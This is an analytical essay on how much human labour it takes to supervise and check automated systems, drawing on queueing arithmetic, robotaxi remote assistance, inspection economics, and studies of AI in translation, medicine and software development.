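The person is busy for the rest of the time, 1 − P₀, and finishes a job every two minutes while busy. Each machine therefore gets a turn every 2N / (1 − P₀) minutes on average. Since it spends 60 of those minutes running or receiving attention, the average wait is

2N / (1 − P₀) − 60 minutes.

| Machines | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait | Machines running, on average |
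|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 48 seconds | 9.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 2.7 minutes | 18.5 |
| 30 | 88% | 7.8 minutes | 25.7 |
| 40 | 99% | 20.8 minutes | 28.7 |

At 20 machines, two-thirds of the theoretical fan-out, the factory loses less than one machine's output to waiting. At 30, more than three machines are in the queue at any moment. Going from 30 to 40 machines keeps only three more running.

How many machines one operator should tend depends on what a stopped machine costs. According to a column in the trade magazine Modern Machine Shop, the more expensive a machine is relative to its operator, the sooner sharing an operator stops saving money. In the example, giving two people 15 machines each, instead of giving one person all 30, keeps about 2.6 more machines running. If a person costs $30 an hour, the second person is worth hiring once an hour of machine time is worth more than about $11.50.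 A factory with expensive machines should therefore have enough operators that they are idle for much of the day.

Pooling cuts the wait without adding staff. If two people share 60 machines and either can take the next call, the average wait falls from 7.8 minutes to 5.4. But pooling requires people who can pick up any machine's problem without knowing its history. They do this less well than the queueing formula assumes, because someone switching to a new machine has to work out what it is doing before they can help.

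Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated one person controlling several drones. Including waiting times reduced the number of drones they predicted one person could control by up to 67%, mainly because of delays while the operator lost track of the situation. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions, the number fell by 36%. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, also found the older fan-out models too optimistic. A 36% cut would reduce the 30 machines in the example to about 19. The same queue forms when a programmer runs several AI agents that stop to ask questions.

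### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the best-known current example of one person supporting many machines. The cars drive themselves, and when a car's software can't reliably determine what to do, it sends a remote assistant a request for advice.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. Each car was getting help from an assistant for 2–4% of its time on the road. By the fan-out formula, one assistant could have served 25 to 50 cars. With 15 to 20 cars, an assistant would have been busy 30–80% of the time, the range in which waits stay short in the factory example. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said that cars already needed help so rarely that reducing it much further would save little.

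The assistants were only part of the staff. The New York Times reported at the time that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Keeping one taxi on the road round the clock takes about 4.2 full-time drivers (168 hours a week divided by 40). If the 1.5 included everyone on the payroll, Cruise used roughly a third of the labour of a conventional taxi. If it included only those on duty at any one time, Cruise used more labour than a conventional taxi. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

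Waymo's newer figures suggest a ratio of cars to agents not far above Cruise's. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent, which looks much better than Cruise's ratio, but some of the fleet is always parked or charging. The cars drive over four million miles a week. If they average 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 are driving at any moment, or 23 per agent.

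The labour per ride is a better measure. Keeping seventy agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. That is about one and three-quarter minutes for each of the week's 400,000 rides, including the time agents spend waiting for a request. The cars drive about ten miles per ride, counting the distance between passengers, which would take a human driver 40 minutes at 15 miles an hour. Remote assistance therefore takes around 4% of the driving labour it replaces. Even if the average speed were twice as high, the share would be less than a tenth.

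This leaves out the mechanics, cleaners, electricians and depot staff. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said its remote assistance agents are a relatively small part of the staff who support the fleet, but it did not give a total. A conventional taxi company also needs mechanics and cleaners, so only the additional ones Waymo needs count against the saving. Outsiders cannot calculate the net saving without Waymo's full staffing figures, but remote assistance is unlikely to cancel it.

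Outsiders also cannot calculate the exception rate. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all of them refused to say, according to his office's 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency varies. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the number of requests means little, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. It also said that requests per mile have fallen materially. Both claims may be true, but the Markey report is right that the public cannot check them.

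Waymo's staffing resembles Garicano's hierarchy. Agents handle simple requests, such as whether a car is empty or clean, in exchanges that typically last only seconds. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, but a more senior team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, the police and towing. So a company can split exceptions by difficulty and use its most experienced people only for the hard ones.

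Agents also make mistakes. The Markey report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

### When every car asks at once

The queueing formulas assume that machines stop independently. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than agents could answer them, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service in the area. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management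 failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

In the factory example, 30 machines that stop at random wait 7.8 minutes on average. If all 30 stop at the same moment, the average wait is 29 minutes and the last machine waits 58. The average exception rate is therefore a poor guide to how many people a company needs. If it hires enough people for the worst hour of the year, most will have little to do the rest of the time, and automation will save less labour.

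Companies have found other ways to keep fewer people on standby, though some of these leave vehicles idle. Waymo began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with fewer questions to remote staff. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take cars out of service when the staff have too much to do, according to its reply to Markey. Aurora's trucks pull over safely if nobody answers. As a last resort, Tesla lets its remote staff drive a stuck car at up to ten miles an hour, which can save sending someone to fetch it.

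### Amazon's shops without tills

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops used cameras and shelf sensors to work out what each customer had taken, so that customers could leave without paying at a till. In April 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that people had to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, compared with Amazon's internal target of 50. More than 1,000 people in India were doing this and related work. At the time of the report, Amazon was removing the system from its Fresh supermarkets in the US, but it continued to sell it to other retailers.

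Amazon called the report inaccurate. It said the workers in India mainly labelled images to improve the system and confirmed only a small minority of shopping visits, when the system's result was uncertain. The two accounts partly disagree about what kind of work this was. Labelling images to train the system is upkeep, and it should shrink as the system improves or the company stops developing it. Settling a bill the system could not calculate is exception handling, which grows with sales. Outsiders cannot tell how the workers split their hours between the two, and without the number of sales they cannot calculate a staff ratio.

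The shops could have saved labour even if people reviewed 70% of sales, provided the reviews were short enough. If a cashier needs two minutes per sale, then counting only cashier and review time, the system breaks even at that rate when a review takes about 2.9 minutes on average. At Amazon's target of 5%, the break-even time is 40 minutes. Reviewing video of a customer who picked up a sandwich may take well under a minute, while reviewing a family's weekly shop could take much longer than scanning it at a till.

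Reviewers of this kind can also work with almost no idle time, because the customer has already gone home and a queue of unreviewed sales only delays the receipt. But a driverless car waiting for an answer may be blocking a street, so Waymo has to keep agents free to respond within seconds. Two systems with the same exception rate can therefore need very different numbers of staff, depending on whether exceptions can wait.

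## When checking a result costs less than producing it

Mistakes that a machine does not detect are found only if someone checks the finished work. The hypothetical office has time to check everything, because a check takes a third as long as doing the case by hand. In other kinds of work, checking takes much longer relative to doing the task, and every employer has to decide which results are worth checking.

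### Deming's inspection rule

Factories have long faced this decision with the parts they buy. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed a rule for it in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, which Michel Baudin's blog (2017) writes as a tipping point:

tipping point = cost of inspecting one part / cost of accepting a faulty one.

The factory should inspect every part if the share of faulty parts is above the tipping point, and none if it is below.

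To see why the answer is all or nothing, call the share of faulty parts p, the cost of an inspection k₁ and the cost of accepting a faulty part k₂. A factory that inspects a share q of its parts pays, per part,

q·k₁ + (1 − q)·p·k₂ = p·k₂ + q·(k₁ − p·k₂).

Each additional inspection changes the total cost by the same amount on average, so a factory should inspect everything if an inspection saves money on average and nothing if it loses money. Deming therefore called acceptance sampling, in which a factory judges a whole batch by a sample, a waste of money.

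The hypothetical office checks 850 cases a month. Each check costs $5 (ten minutes at $30 an hour) and each missed error costs $100, so checking saves money only if the machine gets more than 5% of cases wrong. It gets 1% wrong. The office is spending $4,250 a month to catch eight or nine errors that would cost about $850 if missed, and by Deming's rule it should stop checking.

But then the office would not notice if the error rate rose to 6%. The rule works only if p is known and fairly stable, so the office still needs some checks, though it could manage with fewer. Two hundred checks a month would cost $1,000 and find about two errors at the present rate, compared with ten at the tipping point. Baudin describes a similar practice in factories, which accept parts from trusted suppliers without inspection but inspect everything from new ones until quality improves. For an employer that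 switches to a new AI model, the same practice would mean checking all of the model's output at first.

Deming's rule rests on other assumptions that office work may not meet. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists four: the factory is considering only one part, it tests the final product before shipping it, the product fails that test if and only if the part is faulty, and the factory has spare parts. A faulty part that gets past the first inspection therefore leads to a repair but never reaches a customer. An AI-written letter often goes straight to its reader, so the cost of accepting a faulty one has to include any harm it does.

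The rule also assumes that inspection finds the fault. If inspectors catch only a share c of faults, the break-even fault rate rises to k₁/(c·k₂). Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their permission prompts. At that catch rate, faults would have to be more than seven times as common or as costly to justify the same spending on checks.

### Try, review and redo

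If an AI writes a bad report, someone usually has to write it by hand, because there is no spare to replace it with, as there would be for a faulty part in a factory.

OpenAI's researchers included this cost in a study of paid office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared an AI's work with a human expert's, usually without knowing which was which. Suppose that a person gives a task to the AI, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

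M + R + (1 − w)·H,

where M is the machine's time, R the time to review its work, w its success rate and H the time the task takes by hand. The formula counts a success when the grader rates the AI's work above the human expert's.

Using the AI saves time if this total is less than H, which simplifies to

w > (M + R) / H.

The AI takes only a few minutes, so the break-even success rate is roughly the review time divided by the time the task takes by hand. The tasks took an average of 404 minutes by hand and 109 minutes to review, so the break-even rate is about 27%. An AI can therefore fail at more than two-thirds of its tasks and still save a little time.

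The table gives the paper's speeds relative to a professional working alone and the expected minutes calculated from the formula. The last two rows are hypothetical and use GPT-5's machine time.

| AI | Success rate | Speed without review | Minutes with review and redoing | Speed with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 464 | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 398 | 1.02× |
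| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 373 | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 360 | 1.12× |
| Hypothetical | 80% | 90× | 194 | 2.1× |
| Hypothetical | 100% | 90× | 113 | 3.6× |

GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as the professional without review and 1.12 times as fast when someone reviews its work, which still saves 44 minutes per task. Using GPT-4o adds an hour per task, because most of its work fails the review and the 109 minutes spent reviewing it are wasted.

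Success rates were rising quickly when OpenAI published these figures. GPT-4o and GPT-5 came out fifteen months apart, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, also from the summer of 2025, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Models have improved considerably since then, so the hypothetical rows probably describe current models better than the GPT-5 row does. But even an AI that never failed would be only 3.6 times as fast as a professional if someone still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result. At a success rate of 90%, halving the review time would save more time than eliminating the remaining failures.

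A user can also ask the AI to try again after a failure instead of taking over. If the user repeats this until a result passes, the expected time is (M + R)/w. The break-even success rate is the same, but the gains and losses are larger. GPT-5 becomes 1.39 times as fast as the professional, while GPT-4o takes more than twice as long as the professional.

The formula probably exaggerates how much time failures take. When experts re-examined the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If people redid only the tasks with those ratings, they would redo about 18% of the total, and GPT-5 would make them 2.2 times as fast. The review time may also be too high, since graders had at least two pieces of work to compare. The calculation also leaves out the time a colleague or supervisor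 often spends reviewing a human expert's work.

Other omissions make the AI look better than it is. The tasks came with full instructions, which someone in a real workplace would have to write. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse. Time spent writing instructions raises the break-even point just as review time does, so an hour per task would raise it from about 27% to 42%. The formula also assumes that reviewers can tell good work from bad, but two human graders agreed only 71% of the time.

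### How much of the reasoning the checker repeats

Correcting a machine's draft translation, known as post-editing, takes less time than translating from scratch. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, analysed 90 million words that 879 linguists had translated or revised for one company in 11 language pairs between January 2019 and June 2021. The company's software recorded the working time. Post-editors handled 66% more words an hour than people translating from scratch, so they spent about 40% less time on each word.

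A second linguist revised every text, whether or not a machine had drafted it, and this revision was also 38% faster for post-edited texts. Saving time at the first stage therefore did not add work at the second. Terribile did not measure the quality of the finished translations, although the company set the same standard for both services.

The effect varied widely between language pairs. Post-editing raised speed by 130% from English to French but lowered it by 7% from English to Swedish. It appeared to raise speed by 18% from English to Polish, but only because of a small number of extremely fast jobs, some of which were probably measurement errors. In the other 89% of jobs, post-editors averaged 520 words an hour, compared with 544 for ordinary translation after the same kind of exclusion. Part of the 66% average may reflect easier texts, because the company chose which texts to post-edit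 and these were typically well structured and repetitive. But machine translation was worse in 2019–2021 than it is today, which would make the figure too low for current systems.

Post-editing works well partly because an editor who finds a bad sentence can rewrite it and keep the rest, whereas the GDPval formula assumes that a person starts the whole task again. Editors who changed less of the machine output tended to work faster, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.37 on a scale from −1 to +1), presumably because editors also have to read and compare the sentences they leave alone.

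Doctors who answer patients' messages gain less from a draft. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians at UC San Diego Health to receive AI drafts either immediately or three weeks later. They also compared them with 70 colleagues who had no drafts. Across 10,679 replies, the drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be chance. The study did not measure whether the replies were medically better, but some physicians valued the drafts' compassionate tone.

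One draft from the study shows why writing time hardly fell. A patient had written about elbow pain, and the AI suggested considering an X-ray or physiotherapy. The physician kept the draft's opening sentence, then explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and that an examination should come first. To judge the draft, the physician had to decide what to advise, which is most of the work of answering, so the draft could save only some of the typing.

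*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a Dutch hospital, where 100 clinicians wrote 919 replies and could choose whether to start from a draft. When they kept a substantial part of the draft, the median writing time was 14 seconds shorter than for replies written from scratch, but the median time before they began writing was 19 seconds longer. Median total times were almost equal, at 153 and 157 seconds. Clinicians probably chose drafts for the messages that suited them, so replies might have taken longer if everyone had been required to use drafts.

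Other studies of patient messages disagree about how much time AI drafts save, and even about whether they save or add time. Physician's Weekly reported a trial by Garcia and colleagues in which 162 clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average and spent as long reading and writing as before. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a saving of about 20 seconds per message, which the effort of reviewing drafts may offset. In July 2026, researchers at Dartmouth presented an analysis of 146,000 messages and concluded that drafts can take longer to edit than a reply takes to write, but Patient Care Online (2026) points out that the researchers did not time clinicians at work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, also found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians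 felt less burdened. The drafts may be worth having for their tone or for the relief of not starting from a blank page, but they have not reliably saved labour.

Radiologists can take longer to read an X-ray when they also see an AI's prediction. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. They spent about 2.8 minutes per patient on average, and the AI's predictions slowed them by 4%, or roughly seven seconds.

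A radiologist who must sign off on a diagnosis still examines the whole image, and then must also consider the tool's output. In the GDPval formula, this makes the review time (R) slightly longer than the time the task takes unaided (H), so the tool can't save time even with a 100% success rate. It is worth using only if it improves diagnoses.

Showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them, judged by the combined opinion of five specialists. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but made radiologists less accurate when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated it as independent evidence although both came largely from the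 same image. The AI would have helped considerably if they had combined its prediction with their own judgement correctly, so training might recover some of the benefit.

### Skipping checks on low-risk cases

In breast cancer screening, AI has saved radiologists time by selecting which mammograms need a second reading. In the Swedish programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to a system in which an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

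*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that AI cut the workload of reading mammograms by 44%. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Double reading takes 2,000 readings per 1,000 women, so a 44% cut saves 880. The remaining 1,120 are a first reading for every woman and a second for about 120 of them.

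More detection can mean more follow-up work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants, radiologists recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, with false-positive rates of 1.5% in both. For every 1,000 women, the AI group had about two more recalls and 880 fewer readings. A recall takes far longer than a reading, but each extra recall would have to take hundreds of times as long to cancel the saving.

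Skipping the second reading would not be worthwhile if it left more cancers undetected. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in January, reports the trial's final results. The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI, but the upper limit is within the 20% margin that the researchers had set in advance. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

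This applies Deming's rule separately to groups with different fault rates. A second reading costs the same for every woman but is far more likely to find a cancer when the AI's score is high. In Norwegian screening data, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If the same was true in Sweden, such cancers were about fifty times as common among the examinations that two radiologists read as among the rest.

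In the Norwegian data, however, only 45% of interval cancers received the top score, so a low score is much less reassuring about the cancers that radiologists tend to miss. Gommers and colleagues therefore provide better evidence for dropping the second reading than any test of the scores alone could.

The saving also depends partly on how much checking people did before automation. The MASAI trial removed second readings that were already standard in the Swedish programme, and at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. A hospital where a single radiologist reads each image has no second reading to drop, so it could save reading time only by letting the AI decide some cases alone.

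Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if a hospital used an AI's predictions to decide who reads each chest X-ray. For one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung, their best policy sent most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who couldn't see the prediction, and rarely to a radiologist who could. The policy that minimised mistakes, weighted by seriousness, still saved $4.90 of the $10 cost of each human reading. Nobody has tried this policy on real patients, and radiologists may behave differently if they know they receive only the difficult cases.

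### What a missed error costs

An employer can skip more checks when a miss costs less or when a checker is unlikely to catch it. In the same calculation, the AI alone decides almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100. This agrees with Deming's rule, because a $10 reading by a radiologist would be worth paying for only if it prevented a miss in more than one case out of ten. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists read more of the cases, but their share levels off at 51% because involving them in the other cases would not reduce the expected harm.

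The GDPval figures allow a similar estimate for office work. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or roughly 1.8% of all its results, as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. A review costs $86 and redoing a task costs $361. If only catastrophic failures mattered and reviewers caught all of them, reviewing every result would save money once a catastrophe cost more than about $5,000. If reviewers caught half, the break-even cost would be nearly $10,000. An insulted customer may cost a firm less than that, while a wrong diagnosis can easily cost more.

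To choose which reviews to skip, an employer also needs something like the mammography score, which shows where errors are likely. Much office work has no such score. OpenAI's researchers built an automated grader for GDPval that compares two pieces of work. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Running the grader costs little, so by Deming's rule it is worth using even when faults are rare, and people could then concentrate on the results it marks down. But unlike a software test or a machine-checked proof, the grader imitates experts' judgements, so it is likely to miss the faults that experts miss.

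## Reviewing software written by AI

Software is easier to check than most office work because developers can run automated tests on it. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so in most serious projects another developer also reads each change before it is merged. AI agents also do most of their work in software. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

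### METR's trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of AI coding tools. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial in the first half of 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of the time.

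The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction in time, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent 9% of it reviewing and correcting the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. If a task took 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that would be about 11 minutes of reviewing and correcting and five of waiting. Without those 16 minutes, the task would still have taken about 103 minutes, so checking explains only part of the slowdown. Developers also spent time writing instructions, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so much of the instructing and reviewing was wasted, as it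 was with GPT-4o in the GDPval calculation.

The trial counted the time developers spent on changes their reviewers requested, but not the reviewers' own time. Those changes took about as long with AI as without it, and the submitted code looked similar in quality, so AI probably did not add much to the reviewers' work.

These results come from tools that are now badly out of date, and from conditions that suited people better than AI. The developers knew their code very well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines. Becker and colleagues said that AI might still save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more today, because many later claims about AI's benefits rely on people's own estimates of the time they saved.

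METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have saved no time. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those who did take part held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helps most, so the real saving was probably larger. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR decided to redesign the experiment. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that METR called the results "very weak evidence".

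Time savings can also be estimated without asking anyone to give up AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used GPT-5 to estimate, from records of people's work with agents, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results alone. The estimate excluded failed or abandoned tasks and the work of setting up and managing agents. For example, a program that coordinates five agents may take a day to build, but it is needed only because of the agents, so building it should count as work created by automation rather than as output. The estimate relies on a model's judgement, and the hours people spent managing the agents still have to be subtracted from it.

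### Who does the extra reviewing

A developer who saves time with AI can create more work for colleagues. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers by Increasing the Technical Debt and Maintenance Burden* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects after the launch of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. The projects became more productive, mainly because less experienced contributors produced more. But the code needed more rework, which the core developers had to do. They reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own.

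These figures count contributions, not hours. Assuming each review took as long as before, the extra reviews could explain the whole drop in writing only if core developers had been spending almost three times as long reviewing as writing (19 divided by 6.5). Otherwise, either reviews became slower or core developers wrote less partly for other reasons. The shift still matters because people who know a project's code well enough to review contributions are much harder to find than new contributors.

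Reviewers can also let through problems that the project has to deal with later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced far more code at first, but the gain disappeared after about two months. Automated checks flagged about 30% more possible defects, code complexity rose by about 41%, and both stayed high. He, Miller and colleagues estimate that these problems were a major reason development slowed again. A study that ended after the first month would have found only the benefit. The data come from early versions of the tools, and newer agents may write cleaner code or fix problems afterwards.

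Companies may have the same problem. *Vibe Coding* cites data from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring the performance of engineering teams. The data covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As of May 2026, the gains in individual output had lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had grown several times faster than output.

The time saved may still exceed the extra reviewing. If a developer saves ten hours a week on writing code while a colleague's reviewing rises from one hour to three, reviewing has tripled but the team still saves eight hours. "Review time" in such data also often means the time a change waits for approval, which may be days, rather than the minutes someone spends reading it. The rise in incidents is more worrying, because each one can cause losses for customers as well as extra work for developers.

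### Anthropic's engineers in 2025

Anthropic has published two studies of its own staff. For the first, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result. They recalled figures of 28% and 20% for a year earlier. After the company adopted Claude Code, the number of accepted changes per engineer per day rose by 67%.

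The METR trial is a reason to doubt the self-reported gain, and the number of accepted changes can rise faster than the amount of useful work. Respondents estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done without it. Some of that work was valuable, such as better tests and tools, but it did not replace hours that anyone would otherwise have worked. Since respondents used Claude for 59% of their work, this extra work was roughly 16% of the total. An engineer whose output rose by half would therefore be doing only about 26% more of the work they would have done anyway.

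More than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. They usually worked alongside Claude and checked its work. They preferred to delegate tasks that were quick to check, and one praised Claude for work "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". The same condition determined whether AI saved time in the GDPval calculation.

Most people reported spending somewhat less time on each kind of task, but some spent much more. Some of them had to clean up Claude's code, or work out how it functioned because they hadn't written it. Others chose to spend longer because Claude let them test more thoroughly or persist with problems they would once have abandoned. A simple comparison of time spent before and after would wrongly count this second group's extra hours as oversight work.

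### Agents waiting for people

The second study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), covers a period when agents did much more. It used employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees themselves started and directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

According to Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, the researchers added up the hours of all agents, including those started by other agents, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They assumed a 40-hour week for each employee, so the average employee had 240 agent hours a week. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one. These ratios show how widely people use agents, but not how much labour the agents replace, because a slow agent logs more hours than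 a fast one for the same result, and ten agents that try the same problem log ten times as many hours as one.

In interactive sessions, an agent spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. One employee's description of the agents became the title of a Fortune article, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The agents' requests were also hard to prioritise. An engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a cut finger.

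A waiting agent uses almost no computing power, so it costs far less than an idle factory machine. Agents that wait 80% of the time therefore don't necessarily need more operators, as factory machines would. Hochstein (2026), a software engineer, points out in the blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The 80% also doesn't measure human work, because an agent waits not only while its user reads its last answer but also while the user is at lunch or busy with another agent.

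Because agents spend time waiting for people to reply, more or faster agents would add little unless they also needed less attention. If an agent takes two minutes to do a step and then waits eight for a reply, doubling its speed shortens the cycle from ten minutes to nine, while halving the wait shortens it to six.

### Managing agents instead of doing the task

Employees responded by doing more meta-work, which means directing, instrumenting and checking agents rather than doing the task itself. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. Employees wrote instructions for agents to reuse, planned the work of several agents at once, built dashboards to monitor them and had some agents review the work of others. One employee set up an agent to sort other agents' requests.

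The 22% is the share of 2,000 chats that were classified as being about meta-work, based on one-line summaries. It is often misreported as a share of working time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), based on an article in the Guardian, says that employees spend 22% of their time managing agents. But a chat may take one minute or several hours, and employees do other things besides chatting with Claude. The category also leaves out much oversight work, such as reading an agent's answer in an ordinary coding session. Total oversight time could therefore be higher or lower than 22% of the working week.

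Spending that much time on meta-work would still be worthwhile if it made the rest of the work much faster. Suppose an employee used to spend the whole week on the task itself and now spends 22% of it on meta-work. The employee must then get 28% more done per hour in the remaining time to produce as much as before. If agents double the employee's hourly output in that time, total output rises by 56%.

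The median Anthropic employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who do not manage people spend 16% more. Part of the increase is due to the company tripling in size within a year, but the company also attributes it to the need for trust and accountability between people, according to IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site. In the company's April 2026 survey, 27% of respondents said that Claude had made them more efficient, and 20% said their job had changed from doing tasks to managing several Claudes.

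### More output than anyone can read

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. They converted the agents' output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
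| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

To read everything the AI writes, an engineer or researcher would have to read about 6.4 million words a week. Nobody needs to read all of it, because much of it is intermediate steps, failed attempts and code that never goes into a product. But 250 words a minute is a normal speed for reading prose, and checking code for mistakes is much slower.

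One person could read all the marketing output and still have most of the week left. Reading all the engineering output would take more than ten full-time readers for each engineer, so the company can save labour there only if most of that output goes unread.

Engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits (sets of changes saved to a project's shared record) as in December 2025. Suppose, generously, that this means 5.1 times as much useful work, and that other people do all the reading. Reading everything would take 10.6 people in addition to each engineer, so 11.6 people would do the work that 5.1 did before. The company would save labour only if people read less than about 39% of the output. If useful work has only doubled, that threshold falls to about 9%.

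Engineers already used agents in December 2025, so the calculation covers only the gain since then, and agents' total contribution could be larger. The calculation also treats all output as equally worth reading. A reviewer who looks only at the final changes, the test results and the riskiest files may catch most errors while reading a few percent of the text.

### What the extra code is worth

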